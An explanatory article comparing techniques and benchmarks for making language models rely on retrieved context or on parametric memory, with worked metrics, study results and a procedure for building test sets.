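# Making Language Models Rely on Context or on Parametric Memory: Techniques Compared by Cost and Objective

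## Context, parametric memory and what happens when they disagree

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces the words likely to come next. Its answer to a factual question can come from parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without help, or from context, which is text included in the prompt with the question, such as a news report or a page of a manual. The two usually agree, in which case nobody needs to know which one produced the answer.

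A model's context and parametric memory can disagree when a fact changes after training, as happened with the capital of Equatorial Guinea. In early January 2026, a presidential decree moved the capital from Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz, as AFP reported in *E.Guinea relocates capital to 'city of peace'* (2026). A model whose training data ended in 2025 will very probably answer Malabo if the prompt contains only the question. If the news report comes before the question, the model may answer Ciudad de la Paz or still answer Malabo.

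This matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software fetches documents for a question and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. Developers use RAG largely because a model's memory goes out of date and retraining it for every new fact is impractical. But searches also return irrelevant and false pages. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for techniques that shift the balance between context and memory, is motivated by two problems: models ignore relevant documents that contradict outdated memory, and irrelevant documents distract them. A single page can also give conflicting information. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* page places the capital in Malabo in one sentence and reports the 2026 decree in the next, adding that ministries still operate from Malabo and Bata.

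Four terms describe a document in relation to a question. Gold context is relevant and contains the correct answer. Conflicting context is relevant and supports an answer other than the one in parametric memory; it may be true or false. Misleading context is relevant and supports a false answer. Irrelevant context gives no information on the question. One document can fall under two of these terms, because "gold" and "misleading" describe its relation to the facts, while "conflicting" describes its relation to one particular model's memory. For a model that has Malabo in memory, the cases look like this:

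| Document in the prompt | Answer it supports | Kind of context |
|---|---|---|
| News report of the 2026 decree | Ciudad de la Paz | Gold and conflicting |
| Guidebook from 2019 | Malabo | Misleading, though it agrees with memory |
| Forged notice that names Bata | Bata | Misleading and conflicting |
| Article on the country's fisheries | None | Irrelevant |

The news report and the forged notice both contradict the model's memory, and the prompt may contain little that distinguishes them. Faithfulness means giving the answer that relevant context supports, whether or not it is true, so a perfectly faithful model answers Bata when given the forged notice. Robustness means that irrelevant or misleading context does not make the answer worse.

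### How a prompt becomes an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the first token of "Malabo" has a logit of 6 without any document, and the first token of "Ciudad" has a logit of 4. If these were the only candidates, softmax would give Malabo 88% and Ciudad 12%. If the news report changes the logits to 5 and 8, Ciudad's probability rises to 95%. Hagström and colleagues measure a memory's strength by the top token's probability without context.

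A language model runs in two phases. First it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for later use. Then it produces the answer one token at a time, with a fresh pass through the model for each. A long document mainly adds computation to the first phase, while a long answer adds passes to the second.

The model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each token has a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and adds a mixture of their contents in those proportions. A second component then transforms each token's vector separately. Only attention can carry "Ciudad de la Paz" from the report to the end of the prompt,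 where the answer begins, so researchers have looked for individual heads that favour context or memory. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits.

The logit lens applies that final conversion early, after each layer, to show which answer is ahead at that depth. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, used it on questions about capitals and found that the memory answer and the context answer separated decisively only in the second half of the layers, in every model family they tried. The computation behind the preference may start earlier, before the logit lens can reveal it.

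Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on chosen examples, which changes its parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned). Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. After training, an engineer can add BA to W once, and the model then runs as fast as it did before.

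### Swapped names and fluent forgeries

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answers were people, places, organisations, dates or numbers, and created conflicts by replacing every mention of the answer in the supporting passage with something else, usually of the same type. For example, they replaced Germany with Taiwan in a passage on the American declaration of war in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, a model still answered Germany. They tested versions of T5, a Google text model, which they had fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage, and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

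When the answer in the passage was replaced with another name, a model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with Wikipedia passages, still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. A model trained on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. The Natural Questions model rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and the NewsQA model gave it considerably less often. A large share of the answers matched neither name. Some were made up, and others were stray phrases from the passage. So the swap often kept the model from reading the passage correctly, which is a different failure from relying on memory.

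The measure that later work took over from this experiment hides that third group. The memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitute answers. On questions from the training set, or with answers that also occurred there, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It also rose when the team trained a model on poorly retrieved passages, which more often lacked the answer. Adding swapped passages to the training data had the reverse effect. The ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on training questions and from 9.3% to 0.6% on NewsQA. Accuracy on unaltered NewsQA questions went up, from 21.4% to 25.8%, but on the training questions themselves it dropped from 70.9% to 64.9%.

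Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result by writing the false passages differently. They had each of eight models answer questions from memory and write supporting background. ChatGPT then wrote a passage from scratch to support a different answer. One such passage made the town of Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, and included details such as a royal palace and a listing on the government's website. The team removed passages that did not support their answers, and questions that a model did not answer consistently from memory. Each model then chose between its memory answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

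When the prompt contained only two opposing passages, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. It was below 5% for all five open models.

Xie and colleagues also ran name swaps on the same models, which mostly kept to their memorized answers, especially the three commercial ones. Given a sentence that called London the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. Much of the difference from 2021 therefore comes from how the passage is written, not from the models being newer. Xie and colleagues attribute this to coherence, since a swapped passage is full of details that still point to the old answer. That is plausible, but a passage written to support a claim also tends to repeat it and cite authorities for it, and the experiment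 does not separate these effects. Whichever explanation is right, a RAG system will usually follow a well-written document if it is the only one in the prompt, whether that document is the news report or the forged notice.

This stops holding once the prompt also contains a passage that supports the memorized answer. With one passage for each answer, the ratio on PopQA rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT, 56.8% for PaLM 2 and 65.4% for GPT-4. Even with two passages opposing memory and one supporting it, GPT-4's ratio was still 50.3%. When the opposing passage was cut down to its bare answer, ChatGPT's choice of that answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%, but cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. A search that returns both the report of the decree and an old guidebook is therefore a harder case than one that returns only the report.

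Thin evidence also partly explains the results of Hagström and colleagues, who tested 11 unmodified models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. They scored each model on whether it gave the context's answer when the context was relevant and the answer from its own memory when it was not. Larger models generally scored higher on Natural Questions and on DRUID, a fact-checking set with evidence from the web. On CounterFact, where the whole context is one short factual sentence, scores tended to fall as models got larger. Stronger memory was associated with less use of conflicting CounterFact sentences (rank correlation −0.44), but the correlation was negligible for conflicting Natural Questions passages (0.09).

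### Distraction by irrelevant text

The models of 2022 were often distracted by irrelevant context, which ought to be easier to handle because the right response is to ignore it. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by adding one irrelevant sentence, such as someone's shoe size, to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. OpenAI's Codex, prompted to reason step by step, had solved 95% of the original problems. With the extra sentence, its accuracy fell to 72.4%, and it solved only 6% of the problems under every variant of the sentence tested. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised the two figures to 77.8% and 15%. These figures are now out of date, but adding irrelevant text and measuring the errors it causes is still a good method.

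Irrelevant context also misled models on factual questions. Xie and colleagues asked models questions they had already answered from memory, this time with one irrelevant passage. ChatGPT repeated its memory answer only 9.8% of the time and mostly chose "uncertain". Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, chose an answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. A strong memory helps in this situation. Hagström and colleagues found that memory strength correlated at about 0.36 with keeping the memory answer when the context was irrelevant, on both CounterFact and Natural Questions.

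### What tips the balance

The broadest recent study of these influences is by Fouilhé and colleagues, from September 2026. They tested 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters with prompts that make a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital. The 47,299 prompts covered 218 countries, and on average the models gave the memory answer to 30% of them. The prompts lacked the formatting that chat models normally receive, and answers stopped after ten tokens, which left reasoning models no room to reason. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more useful than the percentages, which will not carry over to a commercial assistant.

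Larger models kept to memory more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across six types of fact. Part of that correlation arises because smaller models don't know some of the facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test even without a conflict, so they had no correct memory to keep to. Capitals are a fairer test, because models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them. In 17 of the 31 models, memory held clearly better for countries that appear often in ordinary text, which suggests that Equatorial Guinea should be easier to correct than France. But this effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

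Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect on how often models answered from memory. On questions about capitals, it lowered the share of answers from memory by 10 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 41 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3.

The wording of the question affected the result more than any other factor. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the memory answer 0% of the time when the prompt had a question-and-answer form, and 95% of the time when it ended with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of".

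Models gave the false answer from the context more often when more text supported it. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the share of context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points, and in the base version of Qwen3-8B from 39% to 97%. Repetition alone had much of the same effect, at least in Pythia, where a second copy of the false sentence brought every size of the model to between 85% and 97%. The effect of unrelated text was unpredictable. A paragraph on plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B.

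The team also negated the statement, so that the prompt denied that London was the capital of Poland. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the share of answers taken from the context fell from 51% to 9%. In the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, it went from 96% to 97%. That model answered London whether the prompt asserted or denied it, so its high score for using the context reflected little more than copying a nearby name.

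## Setting the objective and building a test for it

Whether a model should follow its context depends on its job. A tenant who asks a contract assistant about the notice period wants the one in their lease, even if it is unusual, so the assistant needs faithfulness to the context. A general assistant with a weak search engine receives many useless pages on subjects it already knows, so it mainly needs robustness against irrelevant context. A fact-checker needs both, because a relevant report must be able to override what the model learned in training, while an unrelated one should not change the verdict.

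Research on conflicts has often skipped this step. As Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, point out, earlier studies mostly asked questions about a supplied passage, which takes for granted that the context ought to win. It helps to write down the wanted response for each kind of context before choosing a technique:

| Context | Contract assistant | General assistant | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
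| Relevant, contradicts memory | The document's answer | The document's answer | The verdict that the evidence supports |
| Irrelevant | "The document does not cover this" | The answer from memory | "Not enough evidence", or the verdict from memory |
| Covers part of the question | The covered part only | The covered part, with the rest from memory | A verdict only if the covered part settles it |

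The first row applies when someone has reason to trust the documents; relevant but false documents are a separate problem. The fact-checker's entry for irrelevant context allows two responses, and whoever builds the test has to choose which one is correct, because the two get opposite scores.

### Documents that answer half the question

The EchoQA benchmark, from *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, has a category called complementary context for documents that add to what a model knows without contradicting it. The model could fill gaps in these documents from memory, and whether it should do so depends on the objective.

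Models fill gaps in the reference material by default. In a small pilot for *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions with material that covered only some of the parts, using 30 cases sampled five times each. The rate of claims without support in the material was 0.71 for Claude and 0.90 for Llama. Adding one sentence that told the model to answer only from the material lowered the rates to 0.00 and 0.06. That sentence fixes a serious fault in the contract assistant, but in a general assistant it would remove many answers the user wanted.

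Some questions require both the context and memory. A model asked how far Equatorial Guinea's capital is from the sea may have to take the city from the news report and its location from memory. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested chains of linked facts on DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained all the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains, the models followed chains of up to three links at least 94% of the time. From memory alone, they followed two-link chains only 37–64% of the time, although they knew each individual fact. At six links, Kimi fell to 29% on the invented names and the other two fell to chance. With real names in the prompt, which let the models use memory as well, accuracy at six links was 36–71%. A technique that makes a model more faithful to context by suppressing memory might therefore reduce accuracy on such questions,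 and a test made only of conflicts would not reveal it.

### The design of CUB

The Context Utilisation Benchmark (CUB), which Hagström and colleagues presented at ACL in July 2026, is the most thorough test so far of techniques for making models rely more on context or on parametric memory. Its 11 models are GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, six versions of Qwen2.5, Cohere's Command A, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. The seven techniques are a tuned prompt, separate checking calls, fine-tuning, two forms of contrastive decoding and two settings of a method that switches off attention heads. Some techniques need access to a model's internals, so CUB does not test every technique on every model.

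Each item pairs a question with one context, which is gold, conflicting or irrelevant. The three datasets differ a good deal in how the team obtained those contexts:

| | CounterFact | Natural Questions (NQ) | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Complete a sentence | Answer a search query | Judge a claim True, False or None |
| Test items | 2,499 | 4,945 | 4,302 |
| Mean context length | 46 characters | 1,810 characters | 700 characters |
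| Gold | The true fact | The original Wikipedia passage | Evidence that agrees with the fact-checkers' verdict |
| Conflicting | The fact with a false ending | The passage with a false answer swapped in | Relevant evidence that does not agree with the verdict |
| Irrelevant | An unrelated fact | Another passage from the same page | Evidence that annotators marked irrelevant |

For CounterFact, the team took facts that Pythia 6.9B had memorized, four fifths of them about capitals. They checked that the other models also knew most of these facts. Without any context, GPT-2 XL completed 71.8% of them and GPT-4.1 completed 97.7%.

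To create false answers for NQ, the team asked another language model for a plausible wrong answer in the same format, except for dates, where they used random replacements. They inspected 200 of the results and found about 90% adequate. For irrelevant passages, they used a ranking model to find the paragraph that best matched the question among those before the gold paragraph. This paragraph is a much harder distractor than a random page and closer to what a search engine returns.

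DRUID has the most realistic material. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanovic and colleagues (2025) collected real claims, retrieved evidence for them from the web and had people label its stance. However, of the 2,479 pairs that CUB labels "conflicting", 2,077 contain evidence that the annotators judged insufficient, and the wanted output for these is None. A high score on the conflicting pairs therefore mostly reflects how often a model abstains, and is weak evidence of whether it will give up an outdated belief.

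CounterFact and NQ have a different gap. The team made their conflicting contexts by replacing a true answer with a false one, so all of those contexts are misleading. The closest match to the news report on the 2026 decree is a gold NQ passage for a question the model would otherwise get wrong, but CUB's scores do not separate these passages from gold passages for questions it would have answered correctly anyway.

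Most of the techniques have settings, such as which prompt to use or how many attention heads to switch off. Hagström and colleagues chose the settings with the highest average score on 198 validation items per dataset, 66 for each kind of context. When they tuned COIECD, a contrastive decoding method, this way, the chosen settings made the model ignore the context altogether, which guarantees a perfect score on irrelevant items. They therefore tuned COIECD on gold NQ passages instead. Anyone who tunes a technique on a single average should check that the model still uses the context.

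The mix of items also matters. A third of the DRUID validation items are irrelevant, but only 17 of the 4,302 test items are. The team therefore selected settings on a different mix from the one in the test, and with so few irrelevant test items, a single answer changes the score on them by 5.9 points.

### Two scores and a worked example

The CUB scores in the previous section are averages of binary context utilisation (BCU), the simpler of the benchmark's two measures. Let t_C be the first token of the answer that the context supports, and t_M the token that the model produces from the question alone. Then

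BCU = 1 if the context is relevant and the model outputs t_C, or if it is irrelevant and the model outputs t_M; otherwise BCU = 0

Continuous context utilisation (CCU) measures how far the context moved the model. If p₀ is a token's probability with the question alone and p₁ its probability with the context added, then

CCU = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) if p₁ ≥ p₀

CCU = (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ if p₁ < p₀

The token is again t_C for relevant contexts and t_M for irrelevant ones. CCU runs from −1 to 1. A positive score is the share of the possible rise in the token's probability that took place, and a negative score is the share of the possible fall. CCU requires token probabilities, so CUB omits it for the three models available to the team only through a company's interface.

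One CounterFact item asks the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to complete "The White Stripes originated in". Without context, it gives Detroit a probability of 0.53. The three kinds of context produce these results:

| Context | Output | Scored token, before and after | BCU | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The band originated in Detroit | Detroit | Detroit: 0.53, then 0.99 | 1 | 0.46 / 0.47 = 0.98 |
| The band originated in Bristol | B | B: about 0, then 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 / 1 = 0.99 |
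| A comic was created in Denmark | Michigan | Detroit: 0.53, then 0.01 | 0 | −0.52 / 0.53 = −0.98 |

The published CCU values are 0.99, 0.99 and −0.97 because the team computed them before rounding the probabilities. The example also shows the drawbacks of scoring a single token. "B" counts as Bristol even though the model might have gone on to write Boston, and Michigan gets no credit even though Detroit is in Michigan.

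CCU can reflect a change that BCU does not. Another item pairs the claim that the HPV vaccine raises the risk of cervical cancer with an article that does not settle the matter. The desired output was None. The article raised the probability of None to 0.25, giving a CCU of 0.11, but the model still answered False, so BCU is 0. False is also the correct verdict on the claim, but neither score measures factual accuracy.

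### Reading BCU beside accuracy

On gold items, BCU and accuracy are equal because the context's answer is the true one. On the conflicting items of CounterFact, the context's answer is false, so accuracy falls as BCU rises. With the default prompt, GPT-4.1 mostly rejected the false statements, with a BCU of 25.7 and an accuracy of 72.7% on these items. With a tuned prompt, it accepted nearly all of them, which raised BCU to 95.6 and lowered accuracy to 4.4%.

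That is a success for a contract assistant, because the user wants the document's content even when it conflicts with the model's parametric memory. It would be alarming in a general assistant that reads the open web, since the same prompt would presumably make the model repeat the forged notice that names Bata as the capital. In this case, faithfulness only slightly reduced robustness against irrelevant context, with BCU on irrelevant CounterFact items falling from 96.0 to 94.0. The harm was limited to misleading context, where a model's BCU score rises when it follows the context.

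Accuracy alone can also mislead. On the conflicting DRUID items, GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, reached 69.0% and GPT-4.1 only 39.2%. About three quarters of the claims in this group are false, so a program that always answered False would score higher than both. GPT-4.1 lost accuracy because it more often answered None, as the evidence warranted. BCU ranks the two models more sensibly, with 7.3 for GPT-2 XL and 47.0 for GPT-4.1.

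BCU also has a built-in objective, which is that the model should answer from memory whenever the context is irrelevant. One DRUID item pairs a dubious quotation attributed to Aristotle with a passage on his ethics. Qwen2.5 answered False from memory and None after seeing the passage. The second answer was reasonable, since the prompt's instructions were to say None if the evidence didn't provide an answer, but its BCU score was 0. For a contract assistant, the scoring for irrelevant documents needs to be reversed, so that declining to answer scores 1 and falling back on memory scores 0.

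Neither measure shows where a correct answer came from when memory and context agree. GPT-4.1 scored 99.3% on gold CounterFact items, but it already knew 97.7% of the facts, so the score is almost no evidence of whether it used the context. Fact-checking tests have the same problem. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), every model judged claims better than chance without any evidence. Adding gold evidence raised accuracy by up to 20 points on the FEVEROUS dataset but only modestly on HOVER. Without the no-evidence run, all of the accuracy with gold evidence might have been attributed to good use of the documents.

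### Ways a test can mislead

The best-documented problem in testing is the use of short synthetic contexts. Several techniques reach nearly perfect scores on CounterFact's false sentences but gain far less on NQ and DRUID. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation* compared DRUID with CounterFact and with ConflictQA, Xie and colleagues' set of fluent false passages. Both synthetic sets exaggerated features that are rare in retrieved text, which inflated measured use of the context. On DRUID, single features of a text had surprisingly little association with whether models used it, compared with properties of its source. The test therefore needs documents from the search system that will supply them, and making synthetic passages longer or easier to read is not enough.

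A weak starting prompt can make any technique look good. CUB's default prompt for CounterFact was a fact and a sentence to complete, with little or no instruction and no worked examples, while its default prompts for NQ and DRUID had task instructions and two worked examples. A better prompt alone brought CounterFact scores close to perfect, so Hagström and colleagues suggest that some techniques may only compensate for bad prompts. GPT-4.1's starting BCU of 25.7 may also reflect a weak prompt.

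Paragraphs labelled irrelevant may still contain the answer or hint at it. The NQ annotators marked only the first paragraph that answered each question, so earlier paragraphs should have been safe distractors. But on 244 of the items labelled irrelevant (14%), at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the paragraph. Some of these paragraphs probably do answer the question, while others only hint at the answer, such as a bare page heading "Scythe" for a question about the grim reaper's weapon. BCU gives a model 0 for switching to the correct answer in either case, which could lower the score of a model that reads context well by up to 14 points.

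Averages can also conceal changes in both directions. If irrelevant text lowers a model's chance of answering one question correctly from 90% to 50%, and raises it on another from 30% to 70%, average accuracy does not move. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for this in eight current models by placing about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before exam and trivia questions. They sampled each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, spread over ten different texts. For question i, let Δ_i be the change in the share of correct answers. They then computed

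Instability = (1/N) Σ_i |Δ_i|

and, separately, the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Random variation makes both numbers positive even when the text has no effect. The team estimated how large they would be by chance, by comparing the no-context samples with one another, and subtracted the result.

GPT-4.1's average score on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, did not change, but its instability was 4.3 points and it lost 19.7 points on the worst tenth of the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points on average and 53.2 points on the worst tenth. The models had almost no affected questions in common, so a list of fragile questions for one model is no use for another.

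Random words are an extreme case, though GPT-5.4 was also unstable with web pages. Most of the models ran without reasoning, so the results overstate the problem for systems that use it. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. BCU partly avoids the averaging problem because it penalizes any departure from the memory answer when the context is irrelevant. However, it does not separate changes that make an answer wrong from those that happen to correct it, and a single run is not enough to rule out chance as the cause of either.

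Longer answers need a grader, and the choice of grader can change the result. In Mohammadi's pilot, a clear difference between the two models disappeared when he replaced the model that judged the answers. The RAGAS toolkit's automatic faithfulness score was unsuitable because it penalized models for correctly withholding an answer. Correct answers with an unsupported claim added were the hardest to grade, both for him and for the judge model.

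### Building a test set

A team can build a usable test from its own questions and documents in a few days. The following procedure avoids most of the problems above.

1. Fill in a table like the one at the start of this section, with a scoring rule for every cell. Decide in particular what counts as correct when the context is irrelevant or covers only part of the question.

2. Collect real questions and put each one to the model without context, several times. Sort them into known and unknown for that model. *FutureBench* (2026) does this with questions about news events, and Pandey (2026) uses a similar split to find out whether small models benefit from retrieved passages. Only known questions can reveal whether a document overrides memory, and unknown ones show whether the model can use a document at all.

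3. Give every question several contexts: a gold one, a misleading one, an irrelevant one and, if such cases occur in practice, one that covers part of the question. Keeping the question fixed, as *GRACE* (2026) does with evidence in graph form, means that differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the result. Take the documents from the real search system where possible, and include some true documents that contradict the model's memory. Have a person read the irrelevant ones to make sure that they do not contain the answer.

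4. Set aside part of the questions for tuning, and improve the plain prompt on them before trying anything else. That prompt is the baseline that every other technique has to beat.

5. Run the remaining questions several times with and without each technique. For each kind of context, record how often the model gave the context's answer and how often it was right. Count the questions that changed in each direction, and read the worst ones. Check a sample of the grades by hand.

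6. Weight the results by how often each kind of context occurs in use. Suppose technique A scores 90 on relevant contexts and 40 on irrelevant ones, and technique B scores 75 and 70. If a tenth of the retrieved pages are irrelevant, A wins by 85 to 74.5. If 60% are irrelevant, B wins by 72 to 60.

7. Repeat the second step whenever the model changes, because a newer model may have learned the answers. The makers of *NeoQA* avoided this by inventing news events, which no model can have memorized. Invented events can test whether a model reads its context, but not whether it will give up a belief that it already holds.

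The number of items limits what such a test can detect. With 66 items of one kind, as in CUB's validation sets, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The margin is about 5 points with 400 items and about 24 points with the 17 irrelevant items in DRUID's test set.

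## Prompts and separate checking calls

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest technique to try. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models. A developer can also split the work into several calls, where the model first judges whether the document is relevant and later checks its answer against the document.

### Wording that points to the context

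Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, looked for prompt wordings that make a model follow a passage that contradicts its memory. They swapped names in Natural Questions passages, as Longpre and colleagues had, and tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B only on questions the model could answer correctly from memory.

The smallest change added "based on the given text" to the question. Another put an instruction before the passage. A language model wrote candidate instructions, and the team kept the one that did best on a development set. The opinion prompt presented the passage as a quotation from a narrator, Bob, and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The idea is that a model can answer a factual question from memory, but can get Bob's opinion only from the passage.

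The team also put up to 16 solved examples before the question. Ordinary examples used unaltered passages. Counterfactual examples used passages with a false answer swapped in, and their solutions repeated the false answer, which showed the model what to do when text and memory disagree. The memorization ratio of GPT-3.5, in percent, came out as follows:

| Wording | No examples | Ordinary examples | Counterfactual examples |
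|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6 | 41.0 | 4.9 |
| Instruction | 17.7 | 40.8 | 6.8 |
| Opinion | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Opinion and instruction | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

Ordinary examples made the model more likely to stick to its memorized answers, possibly because it could answer them without using the passages. Counterfactual examples had the largest effect and left little room for the wording to help. Llama 2 followed the same pattern, with its ratio falling from 44.6% to 15.1% with the combined wording and to 5.2% when counterfactual examples were added. None of the prompts did much harm on unaltered passages, where GPT-3.5's answer contained the correct name 90–94% of the time with every prompt tested.

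These prompts are meant to make the model faithful to the context, which Zhou and colleagues assume is reliable. A model that follows the opinion prompt will answer Bata when given the forged notice from the first section. That answer correctly reports what Bob said, but an application that shows users only the answer presents it as a claim about the world.

The same wordings also helped when the context was irrelevant and the right response was to decline. The test used 113 multiple-choice questions about news events, with "I don't know" as an added option and documents that didn't answer 50 of the questions. With the question alone, GPT-3.5 correctly declined 30.6% of those. The combined wording raised this to 87.8%, and the model still got all the answerable questions right. Llama 2 improved only from 14.3% to 36.7%. Adding three solved examples raised its rate to 91.8%, but its accuracy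 on the answerable questions dropped from 88.7% to 43.5%, so the examples had mostly made it more likely to decline. Tests of an instruction to abstain therefore need to include answerable questions too.

### One false sentence and five newer models

Instructions that name the source still have a very large effect on models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are long out of date. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) tested three closed commercial models and two open ones on 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the right type and stated it in one confident sentence. For example, one sentence named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, although he died decades before the series was made.

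The experiments presented the false sentence in several settings. In the simplest, it came directly before the question. In another, the same message first reminded the model of its earlier answer with the words "You said". A third used a real two-turn conversation in which the first turn contained the model's own answer, and the next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. On 100 questions, the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

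The table gives each model's accuracy without context, followed by the percentage of answers that adopted the false sentence:

| Model | Correct without context | Sentence alone | After "You said" | After its own answer in an earlier turn | Instructed to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
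| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer 100% of the time. Switching between these two instructions had a larger effect than any other change in the study.

The models initially answered many of the questions incorrectly, so adopting the false sentence often replaced one wrong answer with another. These initial errors do not explain the commercial models' results, because in the "You said" setting GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Claude on 93.2%. Llama did so on 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83.0% of the others.

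Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to about 85% only after giving their own answer in an earlier turn. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the structure of the conversation, arguing that these models treat "You said" as ordinary user text. But the two-turn version also included a statement that the new source disagreed, which the "You said" version lacked, and that statement may account for part of the drop. DeepSeek's fall to 53.4% overstates how often it kept its original answer, since a quarter of its answers in that setting matched neither candidate and about a fifth matched the original.

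In a chat application, if the model answers "Malabo" before the software fetches the news report, the model may be harder to correct than if the report had been there from the start. Fetching the report before the first answer avoids this problem.

Well-known facts were more resistant. In the two-turn setting, Claude adopted the false answer on 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. For Llama the figures were 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini barely changed. To measure this, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression for each model:

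log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · log(v + 1)

Here p is the probability that the model adopts the false answer and v is the number of monthly page views. The estimates of b lay between −0.38 and −0.50. A rise of one unit in log(v + 1) multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by e^b, which cuts them by 31–40%. Gemini's estimate is the least certain, because its effect was no longer significant when unclear answers were counted as a separate outcome. The frequency of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, a rough sign of how settled the facts are, did not predict whether the model adopted the false answer. PopQA mostly asks about stable facts, such as who directed a film, so this result may not hold for facts that change, such as the location of a capital.

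Instructing models to use their own knowledge worked well for the commercial models and poorly for the open ones. The percentages in the last column apparently leave out answers that matched neither candidate, since the separate figures for the three groups are lower. A model that follows the instruction will also ignore the genuine news report along with the forged notice, and about half the time the model had no correct answer of its own. Jeripity Venkata suggests a milder system prompt that asks the model to check unverified sources against its own knowledge, but did not test one against deliberate deception.

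A model may also dismiss a single sentence more easily than a fluent page. Jeripity Venkata reports that Sun and colleagues found GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was meant to answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the conflicting text was highly plausible.

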